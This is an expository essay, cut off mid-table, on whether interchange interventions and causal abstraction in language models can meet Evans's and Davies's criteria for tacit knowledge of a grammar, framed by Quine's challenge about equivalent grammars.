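# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as a test of Evans's criterion for tacit knowledge of grammar

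## What it means for a grammar to guide a speaker or a neural network

A grammar of a language is a finite set of rules that determines which strings of words are sentences and assigns each sentence a structure, a meaning and a sound form. Speakers conform to such rules without being able to state them. Anyone fluent in English can hear that "John doubted that any senators were drunk" is a good sentence and that replacing "doubted" with "believed" makes it a bad one, but hardly anyone can give the principle behind the difference. Johnson and Lepore give this example in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence* and describe the usual explanation in linguistics, which is that speakers have tacit knowledge of a grammar. Tacit knowledge here means knowledge of rules that speakers cannot state but that shape how they use the language.

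Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what it could mean to know a grammar. *Knowledge of Language*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares speakers to a cyclist who rounds a corner. She moves as certain equations of physics require, but nobody concludes that she knows the equations. Anyone who thinks that speakers have a closer relation to their grammar than the cyclist has to the equations therefore has to argue for it. Neural networks that write fluent English have lately provided a new test case, because experimenters can inspect and change what happens inside them.

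### One language, many grammars

Take a language whose only expressions are *tall*, *very tall*, *very very tall* and so on without end. If the arrow means "may consist of", here is one grammar for it:

- P → *tall*
- P → *very* P

And here is another:

- P → *tall*
- P → D *tall*
- D → *very*
- D → D *very*

Under the two-rule grammar, a phrase (P) grows by adding one *very* on the left, so *very very tall* consists of *very* and *very tall*. Under the four-rule grammar, the intensifiers first combine into a unit of their own (D, for degree), so the same three words consist of *very very* and *tall*. The two grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning that their different rules generate exactly the same strings.

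Which results equivalent grammars must share depends on what one wants from a grammar. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, counted only which strings are well formed under a grammar. Johnson and Lepore also require equivalent grammars to assign the same meanings and sound forms. On either standard, a language that has one finite grammar has infinitely many, a point that Johnson and Lepore trace to Quine. For example, adding to the two-rule grammar a rule that P may consist of *very very* P leaves the language unchanged, as does adding a rule with three *very*s, or four, and so on.

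### Quine's challenge

Quine used this surplus of grammars to challenge Noam Chomsky, who had done most to popularise the idea that speakers know a grammar. He imagined Danish boys who learn English at two schools, one teaching a grammar in the old Latin tradition and the other a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Quine stipulated that the two grammars are extensionally equivalent, and the boys end up speaking alike. A grammar *fits* speech that it describes correctly, and it *guides* speakers only if it causes them to speak as they do. Both grammars therefore fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit native speakers of English, but neither guides them, because they never learned any rules apart from scraps picked up at school.

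Chomsky and his followers wanted something between the two relations. On their view, one of the equivalent grammars is the right one for native speakers because the speakers have it implicitly in mind. Quine objected to the idea that speakers unconsciously prefer one set of rules over another that delivers exactly the same sentences. He did not object to the more modest idea that they have some unconscious habit of building sentences in a treelike way, since nobody could learn infinitely many sentences one by one. He argued that if the alternative grammars were hopelessly complicated, a grammarian could take the simplest grammar that gets the sentences right, and the claim about what speakers have in mind would add nothing.

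Quine's example is a sentence *ABC* that one grammar divides into *AB* and *C* and an equivalent grammar divides into *A* and *BC*, as the two grammars above do with *very very tall*. The grammarian could ask speakers which division is theirs, but the question would contain the phrase "real constituents", which is what the grammarian wanted a test for. Quine called this an "oddly warped circle". He held that talk of implicit guidance makes sense only if it connects with how speakers are disposed to behave in observable circumstances, and that this behaviour must go beyond accepting and rejecting strings. He suggested that speakers might make or accept certain transformations of sentences, or certain inferences, and not others. He also allowed that an inquiry of this kind could in principle persuade him.

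Such evidence narrows the choice of grammar but does not settle it. Suppose speakers answer "How tall is she?" with "Very very". That favours the four-rule grammar, in which *very very* is a unit. But a defender of the two-rule grammar can add a rule that lets *tall* drop out of an answer, and then the enlarged grammars agree again. Each new kind of behaviour eliminates the grammars that fail to match it, but infinitely many survive. Behavioural evidence can also make a grammar look contrived, which is a good reason to drop it in ordinary science, but we still need a fact about the speaker that determines which grammar guides them.

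For Quine, a rule guides a person if it helps cause the person's behaviour and the person can state it. The Danish boys meet both conditions. But a brain state can cause behaviour whether or not the person can put it into words, and tacit knowledge would be the case in which only the causal condition holds. The grammar itself cannot be the cause. Johnson and Lepore, drawing on the philosopher Alexander George, point out that a grammar is an abstract object and can no more cause speech than Santa Claus can cheer up a child, who is cheered instead by the expectation that Santa is coming. They therefore distinguish the grammar, the mental state of knowing it, and the physical state that realises the mental one. A correct theory of any of these leaves several theories of the next one open. To say that a grammar guides someone is therefore to say something about an inner state and its effects.

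Chomsky rejects the terms of the challenge, a position he restated in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine* (2007), a response to Boden's history of cognitive science. A grammar *weakly generates* strings of words and *strongly generates* structured expressions. He holds that only the structures matter for the study of human language, because they are what the mind connects with thought and speech. He doubts that the set of strings is even well defined, since many sentences are deviant yet perfectly understood. Judged by structure, the two grammars for *very very tall* are not equivalent, because they assign it different structures. He also denies that the evidence must come from speakers' judgments. It might come from how children acquire language or how patients with aphasia lose it, from neuroscience or biochemistry, "in fact any source".

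This rightly removes Quine's restriction on the evidence, since there is no good reason to exclude facts about the brain. It does less to solve the problem that several grammars can fit the same language. Suppose the little language also contains *short*, *very short* and so on. A grammar can have a single rule that puts *very* in front of any phrase, or two rules, one for phrases built on *tall* and one for those built on *short*. Both grammars group the words in the same way in every expression. Whether a speaker has one rule or two depends on what is inside the speaker, and we can't determine it from the strings or the groupings. Opinion on the exchange leans towards Chomsky. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports this consensus forty years after the challenge but disagrees with it, arguing that Chomsky never adequately answered the criticisms.

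Johnson and Lepore find two demands in Quine's text. One is to explain how there *could* be evidence that favours a grammar over its equivalents, and the other is to produce some. They think the second is closer to Quine's intention and harder to meet. To illustrate the difference, they imagine a possible world in which people under hypnosis write down the grammar they use. This would show that such evidence is conceivable without giving us any. In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed an answer based on a single internal state that causally explains how a speaker handles all the sentences a rule covers. For human speakers, though, anyone applying his answer has had to rely on indirect evidence about those states.

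### What a language model computes

One might try to get round the difficulty by building a machine that talks as people do and reading the grammar off its program. Jerry Fodor defended a principle of this sort in 1968, arguing that if the best simulation of an organism does something by running through certain operations, the organism tacitly knows those operations. Johnson and Lepore reply that there are infinitely many ways to produce the same behaviour, so the principle needs some standard for the best simulation beyond matching behaviour. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a further complication because they produce grammatical English but no programmer wrote a grammar into them, so there is no list of rules to read off.

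In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how language models work. A language model is an artificial neural network, made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, transforms it and passes the result on. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. This list is initially the same for every occurrence of the token. Layer by layer, the network then revises it through a mechanism called attention, which computes for each token a weighted combination of information from the others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers for *it* can in this way come to reflect that *it* refers to the class. From the numbers after the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Given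 "To be or not to", it may put most of the probability on *be*. To write a longer text, it adds a likely token to the end and runs again.

A *hidden state* is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer and one word position while it processes an input. A model with twelve layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state, which is small by today's standards, produces 60 hidden states, or 46,080 numbers, for the five words "The keys to the cabinet". These numbers are all *activations*, which the network computes afresh for each input. The *weights* are the numbers that fix how strongly each unit affects the next. Training sets them through many small adjustments that improve the model's predictions over an enormous body of text, and they then stay the same for every input.

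The distinction between weights and activations matters when asking where a grammar might be in a neural network. A person who knows English still knows it while asleep or thinking about something else, and what lasts in the same way in a network is the weights. But the weights have an effect only through the activations they help produce, and most of the experiments that bear on Quine's question alter activations. An experimenter who finds something in a hidden state has found a passing event in the processing of one sentence, and still has to connect it to a lasting state involved in processing all of them.

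### Interventions

Linguists first test a model's grammar by its behaviour. A model that follows English agreement should give *are* a higher probability than *is* after "The keys to the cabinet", although the nearest noun, *cabinet*, is singular. Modern models do well on a wide range of such tests, and Millière and Buckner take this as evidence that the models are sensitive to abstract syntactic structure. The cabinet example excludes the shallow rule "agree with the nearest noun", but not "agree with the first noun", which also gives *are*. An example like "Behind the keys the cabinet" can exclude that rule, because the first noun is plural but the verb should be singular. Well-chosen sentences can expose any rule that sometimes gives the wrong result, but they cannot distinguish between extensionally equivalent grammars, which generate the same sentences, so the network is in the same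 position as Quine's schoolboys.

One way to look inside a network is to train a second, smaller program to recover a grammatical property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, from the hidden states alone. If the program succeeds, the hidden states contain that information. But as Millière and Buckner stress, this is only a correlation, and the network may not use the information when it predicts the verb.

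Testing whether a network uses grammatical information requires an *intervention*, which sets some part of a system to a chosen value from outside and lets the rest run normally. In a language model, the experimenter lets the network process a sentence up to some layer, overwrites all or part of a hidden state, and lets the remaining layers compute from the altered numbers. The weights and the input stay the same, so any difference between the final probabilities and those of an undisturbed run is an effect of the change. In 2022, Karim Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model got worse at subject–verb agreement. Millière and Buckner count this as strong evidence that the model uses that information.

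Erasure shows that something in the hidden state matters for agreement, but not how, because it would impair both a network with a single agreement rule and one with a separate rule for each kind of subject. The experiments in later sections are more precise. They transplant part of the hidden state computed for one sentence into the hidden state computed for another, and test whether the output changes as a particular set of rules predicts.

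No one can change a single quantity inside one of Quine's native speakers and rerun the same sentence. Brain injury, stimulation and the like interfere with the causes of speech, but only coarsely. In a neural network, an experimenter can read every number, alter any of them, and repeat the run as often as needed. Results from networks will not settle which grammar guides an English speaker, because the models learn from text and computer code rather than speech and, as Millière and Buckner note, take in orders of magnitude more words than any child hears. But experiments on networks can show whether lack of access was the only obstacle to telling which grammar guides a system.

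Interventions may even satisfy Quine's own standard. He asked for dispositions to behave in observable ways in observable circumstances. An overwritten hidden state is an observable circumstance, and the network's next-word probabilities are observable behaviour. Two networks could agree on every sentence of English and still respond differently when someone alters the same part of each, because they produce those sentences differently. But, as Quine's circle should lead us to expect, a grammar doesn't specify which numbers in the network correspond to its subject or its verb phrase. The experimenter has to choose the correspondence, and with enough freedom in that choice, the wrong grammar might pass as easily as the right one. It is therefore unclear whether experiments on the inside of a network can show that one grammar guides it and an extensionally equivalent grammar merely fits.

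## Evans's common-cause condition for tacit knowledge

### A language of 100 sentences

Evans set out his answer in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), using a language with only 100 sentences. Each sentence couples one of ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on) with one of ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on). If *a* names John, *b* names Harry, *F* means bald and *G* means happy, then *Fa* means that John is bald and *Gb* means that Harry is happy. These rules assign meanings, whereas the rules for *very very tall* grouped words, but Evans intended his account of tacit knowledge to cover both.

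A theory of meaning for this language has to deliver, for each sentence, the condition under which the sentence is true. It derives these conditions from axioms, statements that it takes as given. The simplest theory, T1, has 100 axioms, one per sentence. Here are three of them:

| Sentence | True if and only if |
|---|---|
| *Fa* | John is bald |
| *Ga* | John is happy |
| *Fb* | Harry is bald |

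T2 has 21 axioms. Ten state what the names denote, ten state which objects satisfy the predicates, and one states how names and predicates combine:

- *a* denotes John.
- An object satisfies *F* if and only if it is bald.
- A sentence that couples a name with a predicate is true if and only if the object that the name denotes satisfies the predicate.

T3 has 20 axioms. It keeps the name axioms of T2 but has no separate rule of combination, because each predicate axiom includes its own:

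- *a* denotes John.
- A sentence that couples a name with *F* is true if and only if the object that the name denotes is bald.

T1 gives the truth condition of *Fa* directly. T2 needs all three axioms shown to derive it. Since *a* denotes John, the rule of combination implies that *Fa* is true if and only if John satisfies *F*, which he does if and only if he is bald. T3 needs two axioms. All three theories give the same results for all 100 sentences, so they are extensionally equivalent, and anyone who understands the language conforms to all of them. T2 has one more axiom than T3, which makes it five per cent longer. The philosopher Martin Davies refers to this difference in the subtitle of his 1987 paper developing Evans's proposal, "Can a Five per cent Difference Matter?"

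### Why the states are not beliefs

Evans denied that speakers unconsciously believe the axioms of a theory of meaning and work out the meaning of each sentence from them. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, suspected that Evans's argument was decisive. A rat made sick by a poisonous food will avoid that food in future. We might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but avoiding the food is all that this "belief" ever leads it to do. A person who believes that something is poisonous may avoid it, warn the family, keep quiet in the hope that the family eats it, or take a little every day to build up a tolerance. What the person does depends on what else they believe and want, and Evans held that a state is a belief only if it can combine with other beliefs and desires in this way.

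The state behind an axiom such as "*a* denotes John" is more like the rat's. It only helps the speaker understand and produce sentences that contain *a*, and it is hard to think of a desire that would make the speaker use it for anything else. By contrast, someone who knows what a whole sentence means, for example that *Fa* means that John is bald, can use this knowledge to tell the truth, to lie or to decide when to say nothing. A linguist who has learned the axiom for *a* explicitly can use it just as freely, so Evans's point is about the kind of state ordinary speakers are in, not the content of the axiom.

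Evans added that speakers need not have the concepts a theorist uses to express the rule, and that tacit knowledge does not combine with their beliefs to produce new ones. Davies also distinguishes tacit knowledge from belief. Drawing on both philosophers, Budding (2025) explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that the two differ because speakers are usually unaware of what they tacitly know and use it only for narrow purposes such as forming sentences, whereas beliefs serve many purposes.

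Waights Hickman, however, argues in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding* that speakers have rational access to semantic facts and principles, and so describes their knowledge as implicit rather than tacit. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosophy blog post, instead concludes that the states Evans described are not knowledge of any kind. If so, "tacit knowledge" is a poor label, but one can still ask which theory describes the causes of a speaker's behaviour, and the same question makes sense for a system that has no beliefs.

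### Dispositions and the states behind them

Having ruled out beliefs, Evans proposed that each axiom describes a disposition to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. Speakers tacitly know that *a* denotes John if, on hearing *a* coupled with any predicate whose satisfaction condition they tacitly know, they are disposed to judge that the utterance is true if and only if John meets that condition. For example, if they tacitly know that *G* applies to happy things, then on hearing *G* coupled with *a* they will judge that the utterance is true if and only if John is happy. Likewise, speakers tacitly know that *F* applies to bald things if, on hearing *F* coupled with any name whose denotation they tacitly know, they are disposed to judge that the utterance is true if and only if the name's bearer is bald.

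This is not yet enough to separate T2 from T1. A speaker who has memorised all 100 truth conditions one by one will make the right judgement about John whichever predicate she hears with *a*, so she seems to have the disposition that corresponds to the axiom for *a*. *Interpreting Images*, a book chapter on how people understand pictures, calls this a weak-blooded sense of "disposition", in which anyone who tacitly knows T1 also tacitly knows T2.

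Evans therefore used "disposition" in a "full-blooded" sense. To say that speakers have a disposition in this sense is to say that some underlying state of theirs causes the whole pattern of responses. Tacit knowledge of T2 then requires 20 such states, one for each name and each predicate. The causal explanation of the speaker's reaction to any one sentence involves two of them, and each state helps to explain the reactions to all ten sentences that contain its word. Tacit knowledge of T1 requires 100 states, each of which explains the reaction to one sentence. The common-cause condition is that a speaker tacitly knows the rule for *a* only if a single state helps to explain the responses to *Fa*, *Ga*, and the other eight sentences that the rule covers.

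### Learning, loss and revision

Evans thought that a satisfactory neurophysiological account of linguistic competence would settle which theory a speaker tacitly knows, but that evidence from learning and loss could favour T2 before such an account was available. Suppose that a learner masters *Fa*, *Ga* and *Fb* and then understands *Gb* on first hearing it. A state for *G* and a state for *b* would explain this, but separate states for the first three sentences would not. Or suppose that when speakers stop understanding *Fa* through illness, injury or forgetting, they also tend to stop understanding the other sentences with *a*, or the other sentences with *F*. This suggests that the lost sentences depended on the same state. Davies added evidence from revision, meaning how a change in the speaker's understanding of one sentence spreads to others. The table shows what each theory leads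 us to expect.

| What happens | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learner who has mastered *Fa*, *Ga* and *Fb* hears *Gb* | Does not understand it | Understands it | Understands it |
| Damage disables the state for the word *a* | There is no such state, so sentences go one at a time | All ten sentences with *a* go | All ten sentences with *a* go |
| The speaker changes her mind about what *F* means | Each sentence with *F* needs its own correction | All ten sentences with *F* change | All ten sentences with *F* change |
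| The speaker changes her mind about what coupling a name with a predicate means | Each sentence needs its own correction | All 100 sentences change | Each predicate needs its own correction |

Learning and loss distinguish T1 from the other two theories, but not T2 from T3. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* credits Davies with using revision to distinguish these two. Suppose the speaker has taken *Fa* to mean that John is bald now, then discovers that such sentences are always about the previous day. If she tacitly knows T2, she only has to change the rule of combination, and she will take *Gb* to mean that Harry was happy yesterday without further correction. If she tacitly knows T3, she has no such rule and must revise the states for all ten predicates.

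Evidence from revision can support T2 more strongly than it can refute it. A single correction that changes the speaker's understanding of all 100 sentences is hard to explain under T3. But if only the ten sentences with *F* change, the speaker may still tacitly know T2 and have taken the correction to be about the meaning of *F*. Destroying the state behind T2's rule of combination might make the speaker lose all 100 sentences at once, but that loss would be weak evidence for T2 because deafness could also cause it. A consistent new reading of every sentence would be stronger evidence, because general damage to hearing, memory or attention would not produce it.

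### Davies's mirror constraint

Wright objected that Evans's definitions of the dispositions are circular. The definition for names mentions tacit knowledge of predicates, and the definition for predicates mentions tacit knowledge of names, so neither can be understood without the other. Wright conceded that this matches how we ordinarily think of understanding a word, as understanding sentences that contain it provided one understands the rest. But he thought that a description of a disposition should specify, without circularity, what it is a disposition to do and in what circumstances.

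Davies's 1987 condition avoids the circle because it mentions only judgements about whole sentences. It is a version of his mirror constraint, which requires the causal structure of the speaker to match the derivational structure of the theory. *Interpreting Images* gives the condition roughly as follows. If the axioms that determine the meanings of a group of sentences also determine the meaning of a further sentence, then the states that explain the speaker's judgements about the group must together be enough to explain the speaker's judgement about the further sentence. In T2, for example, the axioms used for *Fa* and *Gb* also determine the meanings of *Ga* and *Fb*. If a speaker tacitly knows T2, whatever explains her understanding of *Fa* and *Gb* must be enough to explain her understanding of *Ga* and *Fb*.

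In this form, the condition runs only from the theory to the speaker, which makes it too weak. T1's axioms for a group of sentences determine the meanings of only those sentences, so any competent speaker would count as tacitly knowing T1, including one who tacitly knows T2. For the theory to mirror the speaker, the condition must also run from the speaker to the theory, so that whenever the states behind some judgements are enough to explain a further judgement, the corresponding axioms are enough to derive it. T1 then fails for any speaker who understands *Ga* by means of the states that explain her understanding of *Fa* and *Gb*.

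Even the two-way condition does not separate T2 from T3. T2 needs its rule of combination to derive anything, so the axioms for any group of sentences include that rule. The other axioms depend only on which names and predicates occur in the group, and so do T3's axioms. To separate the two theories, the constraint has to cover what happens when something in the speaker changes.

A case Davies invented gives another reason to consider change. A speaker's brain has 100 compartments, each of which stores one axiom of T1. By coincidence, the compartments form a grid, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate, and nutrients reach them along the rows and columns. If the supply to the row for *a* fails, the speaker can no longer understand any of the ten sentences that contain *a*, just as if a single state for *a* had failed. The case also satisfies the original condition. The explanation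 of her judgements about *Fa* and *Gb* includes an open supply to the rows for *a* and *b* and the columns for *F* and *G*, and the compartment for *Ga* depends on row *a* and column *G*. The condition therefore implies that she tacitly knows the compositional theory, although she has only a list of 100 separate facts. Her learning history would presumably have shown this, since she would have had to acquire the facts one at a time, but the pattern of loss is misleading.

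Davies dealt with this case by adding a clause about revision. If the speaker revises her judgement about the further sentence, the states that explain her judgements about the group must also explain corresponding revisions in those judgements. The speaker with the grid fails this test, because if she learns that she was wrong about *Ga*, the contents of one compartment change and the other 99 stay the same.

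*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this is enough, because revision is only one more causal pattern and an accident might produce it too. For example, a repair mechanism in the grid might respond to a change in one compartment by rewriting the other nine in the same column. Davies might reply that, to rewrite them correctly, the mechanism would have to work out what *F* now contributes to each sentence, which would make it the common state that Evans was looking for. This is plausible, but it assumes that we can distinguish a state that carries the information that *F* means bald from one that merely affects the sentences containing *F*. According to the post, Davies never gave a full account of that difference.

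### Wright's other criticisms

Wright also asked why a theory of the speaker should use the axioms of T2. One could keep T1, which already gives the right truth conditions, and add a claim with no semantic content, for example that a single neurophysiological state contributes to the speaker's competence with every sentence that contains *a*. Together, these would describe both the speaker's dispositions and their causal structure, so there would be no need to state what *a* denotes.

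Davies's speaker with the grid is a problem for this suggestion. An open supply to the row for *a* is a single state that contributes to her competence with every sentence containing *a*, so the supplemented T1 is true of her, as it is of a speaker who has one state for the meaning of *a*. To tell the two speakers apart, we would have to say more about what the common state does. The natural way is to say that it makes the speaker take the sentences to be about John, which is very close to the axiom Wright hoped to do without. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports a different reply from the philosopher Alexander Miller, that if a theory has to meet constraints that ensure it delivers the meanings of sentences, then it is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms are about.

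Wright also noticed that Evans required only 20 states for T2, which has 21 axioms. Anyone with the 20 dispositions Evans defined already understands what coupling a name with a predicate means, because that understanding is part of the dispositions. T2's rule of combination therefore describes nothing further in the speaker, yet T2 cannot derive the meaning of any sentence without it. Evans's 20 states fit T3 better, because each of its predicate axioms includes the rule of combination. The evidence from revision gives T2's extra axiom a twenty-first state to describe, one that helps explain the response to all 100 sentences.

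Wright also worried that, if Evans is right, choosing the basic categories of a theory of meaning requires data on which new sentences learners come to understand and which sentences patients lose together. Philosophers who construct such theories have largely ignored these data and taken their categories more or less unchanged from the logician Gottlob Frege. Wright acknowledged that this might show only that philosophers have not kept up with Evans. The criticism applies better to those philosophers than to Evans's condition, which makes a claim about the causes of speech and so ought to need empirical evidence.

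A more serious problem for the condition is what counts as one state. Wright raised it briefly when he wrote that it was unclear how Evans would decide whether neurophysiological states were the same or distinct. Suppose we count the ten memories of sentences with *a*, held by the speaker who memorised 100 truth conditions, as one state. That state contributes to all ten responses, so she meets the condition for the rule about *a*. The obvious reply is that it is really ten states, because a different part of it is active in each response. But this assumes a principled way to divide a brain or a neural network into states, which the condition does not supply.

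Wright's own proposal weakens the link between axioms and states. He compared speakers to homing pigeons, whose navigation we might explain by first writing a program that would get them home and then investigating how their bodies carry it out. The program would consist of items of information that the pigeon embodies, but Wright saw no reason why each item should correspond to a single physical state or produce its own disposition. He admitted that it was unclear what embodying information amounts to. Christopher Peacocke proposed that a grammar specifies what information a mechanism draws on but not the steps it takes. Both proposals require less than Evans's did, so they are less able to distinguish T2 from T3.

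### Davies's three conditions for neural networks

In 1990 Davies applied his account to neural networks and set three conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding explains them with a network that completes prompts about landmarks in Paris and Berlin. The first condition, *semantic description*, is that the system's input and output states must represent something. A language model seems to meet it, since its inputs and outputs are words with conventional meanings.

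The second and main condition is *causal systematicity*. Suppose several input-output pairs share a pattern, as when a network answers "Paris" to various prompts about the location of the Eiffel Tower. Davies asked whether the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all these cases. If it does, the process is causally systematic relative to that pattern. This generalises Evans's requirement. A speaker who tacitly knows T2 is causally systematic relative to the pattern that sentences with *a* are about John, whereas a speaker who has memorised T1 is not.

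The remaining condition, *syntactic structure*, explains how the right inputs reach the common mechanism. "Syntactic" here refers to the physical properties of an input state that determine its effects, not to grammar. All inputs that fall under a rule must share such a property. If sentences containing *a* had nothing physical in common, it would be hard to see how one mechanism could respond to all and only those sentences.

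Davies argued that networks with distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity across many units represents each input, do not meet this last condition. The pattern for *coffee* in "drinking coffee" is likely to differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs need not share any property that could engage a common mechanism. Davies concluded that without a shared property, the network cannot be causally systematic and has no tacit knowledge of the rule.

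Budding replies that Davies asked for too much. In a language model, inputs with similar meanings produce similar lists of numbers, and Budding argues that this similarity is enough to send them through the same processing even if no part of the lists is identical. Single words also do at first share a property of the kind Davies wanted, because every occurrence of a token, including both occurrences of *coffee*, starts out as the same list of numbers, apart from the information about position that some models add.

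That would be enough for Evans's language, in which every rule except T2's rule of combination is about a particular word, but most rules of English grammar are about categories. The rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb covers both *keys* and *students*, which begin as different lists of numbers, so the network must learn to give them something in common. Budding's weaker condition may not identify this common feature, because overall similarity is a poor guide to grammatical category. The numbers for *keys* probably resemble those for *key* more closely than those for *students*, yet *key* and *keys* need different verbs. The test should be whether all plural subjects share some feature that the later layers use to choose the verb.

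Budding cites an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues as evidence that some language models are causally systematic. They edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The change carried over to paraphrases and related prompts, and the edited model mentioned the Brandenburg Gate when describing a walk to the tower. This resembles the revision Davies required, since one change coherently altered a whole group of judgements. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. It also concerns a fact about one landmark, so it is at best an analogy for a rule of grammar.

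Budding also proposes interventions as a general way to tell a common cause from memorisation. Changing a common factor should affect the output for every input of the relevant type, while changing one memorised item should affect only that item. Davies's grid shows that an intervention must affect the right sentences in the right way. Closing the supply to the row for *a* affects exactly the ten sentences that contain *a*, but it leaves the speaker unable to interpret them. If she had a state for the meaning of *a*, replacing it with her state for the meaning of *b* would make her take all ten sentences to be about Harry.

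## How interchange interventions test whether a network implements an algorithm

In an *interchange intervention*, the experimenter runs a network on a *base* input, replaces part of its hidden state with the same part from its run on a *source* input, and lets the network finish. For example, if a network had learned Evans's language, copying the part that holds the meaning of the name from *Gb* into *Fa* should make it interpret *Fa* to mean that Harry is bald.

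Testing a grammar requires a prediction of this kind for every swap and a definition of when a network satisfies those predictions. The theory of causal abstraction provides both.

### Causal models and constructive abstraction

A *causal model* is a set of variables with a function for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use causal models to describe algorithms and neural networks in the same terms. For example, this causal model chooses a verb to follow "Today the key", "Today the keys", "Yesterday the key" or "Yesterday the keys":

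- Day is *today* or *yesterday*, and Noun is *key* or *keys*. These two variables are the input.
- Tense is present if Day is *today*, and past if Day is *yesterday*.
- Number is singular if Noun is *key*, and plural if Noun is *keys*.
- Verb is *is* for present singular, *are* for present plural, *was* for past singular and *were* for past plural.

A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are its units, and the weights determine the function that computes each one.

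A *hard intervention* sets some variables to fixed values and switches off the functions that would normally compute them. If we run the algorithm on "Yesterday the key" and set Number to plural, Tense is still past, so Verb becomes *were*. Supplying an input is also a hard intervention, since it sets the input variables. We write *M*[*i*] for the values of all the variables in a model *M* after an intervention *i*.

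An *alignment* between an algorithm *H* and a network *L* assigns each variable of *H* a group of units in *L* and a function that translates their activations into a value of the variable. For the variable Number, the group might be 100 of the 768 units in a hidden state, and the function would translate some patterns of activation as singular and others as plural. The groups cannot overlap, and the alignment ignores units outside them. Together, these functions define a function τ from states of *L* to states of *H*, and a function ω from interventions on *L* to interventions on *H*.

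The algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the network under this alignment if, for every intervention *i* that ω can translate,

τ(*L*[*i*]) = *H*[ω(*i*)]

On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm. If the two results always match, the algorithm correctly describes how the network responds to interventions as well as to ordinary inputs, though in much less detail. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced this notion in 2019. Their version requires every possible setting of the units to have a translation, whereas Geiger and colleagues allow some settings to have none.

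The condition does not require the network's wiring to match the algorithm's exactly. In the algorithm, Tense depends only on Day, but the network's units for Tense may also receive signals from the noun, as long as those signals never change which tense the activations translate to.

Inputs and outputs are words, so their translation is obvious. For an intermediate variable such as Number, the experimenter takes the translation from the algorithm. The algorithm sets Number to plural for "Yesterday the keys", so whatever activations the chosen units have while the network processes that input count as plural. This gives a translation only to activations that some actual input produces, which is why experimenters copy values from a source instead of inventing them. If two inputs with different values of Number produced exactly the same activations in the chosen units, no consistent translation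 would exist, and the alignment would fail.

### Swapping the number of a subject

Suppose a language model completes all four prompts correctly. We suspect that part of its layer 6 hidden state for the last word encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. The base is "Yesterday the key" and the source is "Today the keys".

We first run the algorithm on the base with Number set to plural, its value for the source. Tense remains past, so the algorithm gives *were*. We then run the network on both prompts and save the two hidden states. We copy the suspected part of the source's hidden state into the base's, run the remaining layers, and see which of the four verbs gets the highest probability.

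If the network gives *were* after we copy the part from the source run into the base run, it matches the algorithm. This result is informative because the base alone gives *was* and the source alone gives *are*. If the network instead gives *are*, the part we copied evidently carries tense along with number. If it still gives *was*, either the part plays no role in the choice of verb or the network has other information about number that outweighs it.

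A single match could be luck, so experimenters test many pairs and report the *interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Let *L*(*b*, *s*) be the network's output for base *b* after a swap from source *s*, let *H*(*b*, *s*) be the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then for *n* pairs

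IIA = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[*L*(*b*, *s*) = *H*(*b*, *s*)]

where the sum runs over all the pairs. Here are five invented results for a swap of Number.

| Base | Source | Algorithm | Network | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday the key | Today the keys | *were* | *were* | 1 |
| Today the keys | Yesterday the key | *is* | *is* | 1 |
| Yesterday the keys | Today the key | *was* | *were* | 0 |
| Today the key | Yesterday the key | *is* | *is* | 1 |
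| Yesterday the keys | Today the keys | *were* | *were* | 1 |

The IIA is 4/5, or 80%. In the last two rows, however, base and source have the same number, so the algorithm predicts no change, and the network would have passed even if the part we swapped did nothing. Only the other three rows are informative, and the network passes two of them.

Geiger and colleagues point out that if the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. IIA therefore extends the behavioural tests that linguists already use. It requires less than constructive abstraction because it compares only outputs, and only for the pairs chosen for testing. Testing every pair is possible only for tiny problems. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for a task with 81 possible inputs and checked all the swaps, including 531,441 in which two variables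 took their values from two different sources. A natural language has too many sentences for this, so researchers have to choose a sample.

### From units to directions

Early experiments copied whole hidden states. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) did this at the particular layers and word positions where they looked for each variable of their algorithm. In the example with the keys, this would fail if the hidden state for the last word held both number and tense, because copying the whole state would also copy the source's tense. The experimenter would then have to copy only part of the state, and the simplest part to try is a group of units.

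But a network with distributed representations may have no units that are just for number, since each unit can help to represent several things at once. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what goes wrong with a network of two hidden units that computes the logical "and" of two inputs. We can read it as a rule of English: a regular verb in the present tense takes *-s* if its subject is third person and singular. The inputs are 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the network adds *-s* if the sum of the units is above 1.8. The units compute

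- unit 1 = 0.94 × third person − 0.34 × singular
- unit 2 = 0.34 × third person + 0.94 × singular

| Subject | Third person | Singular | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Adds *-s* |
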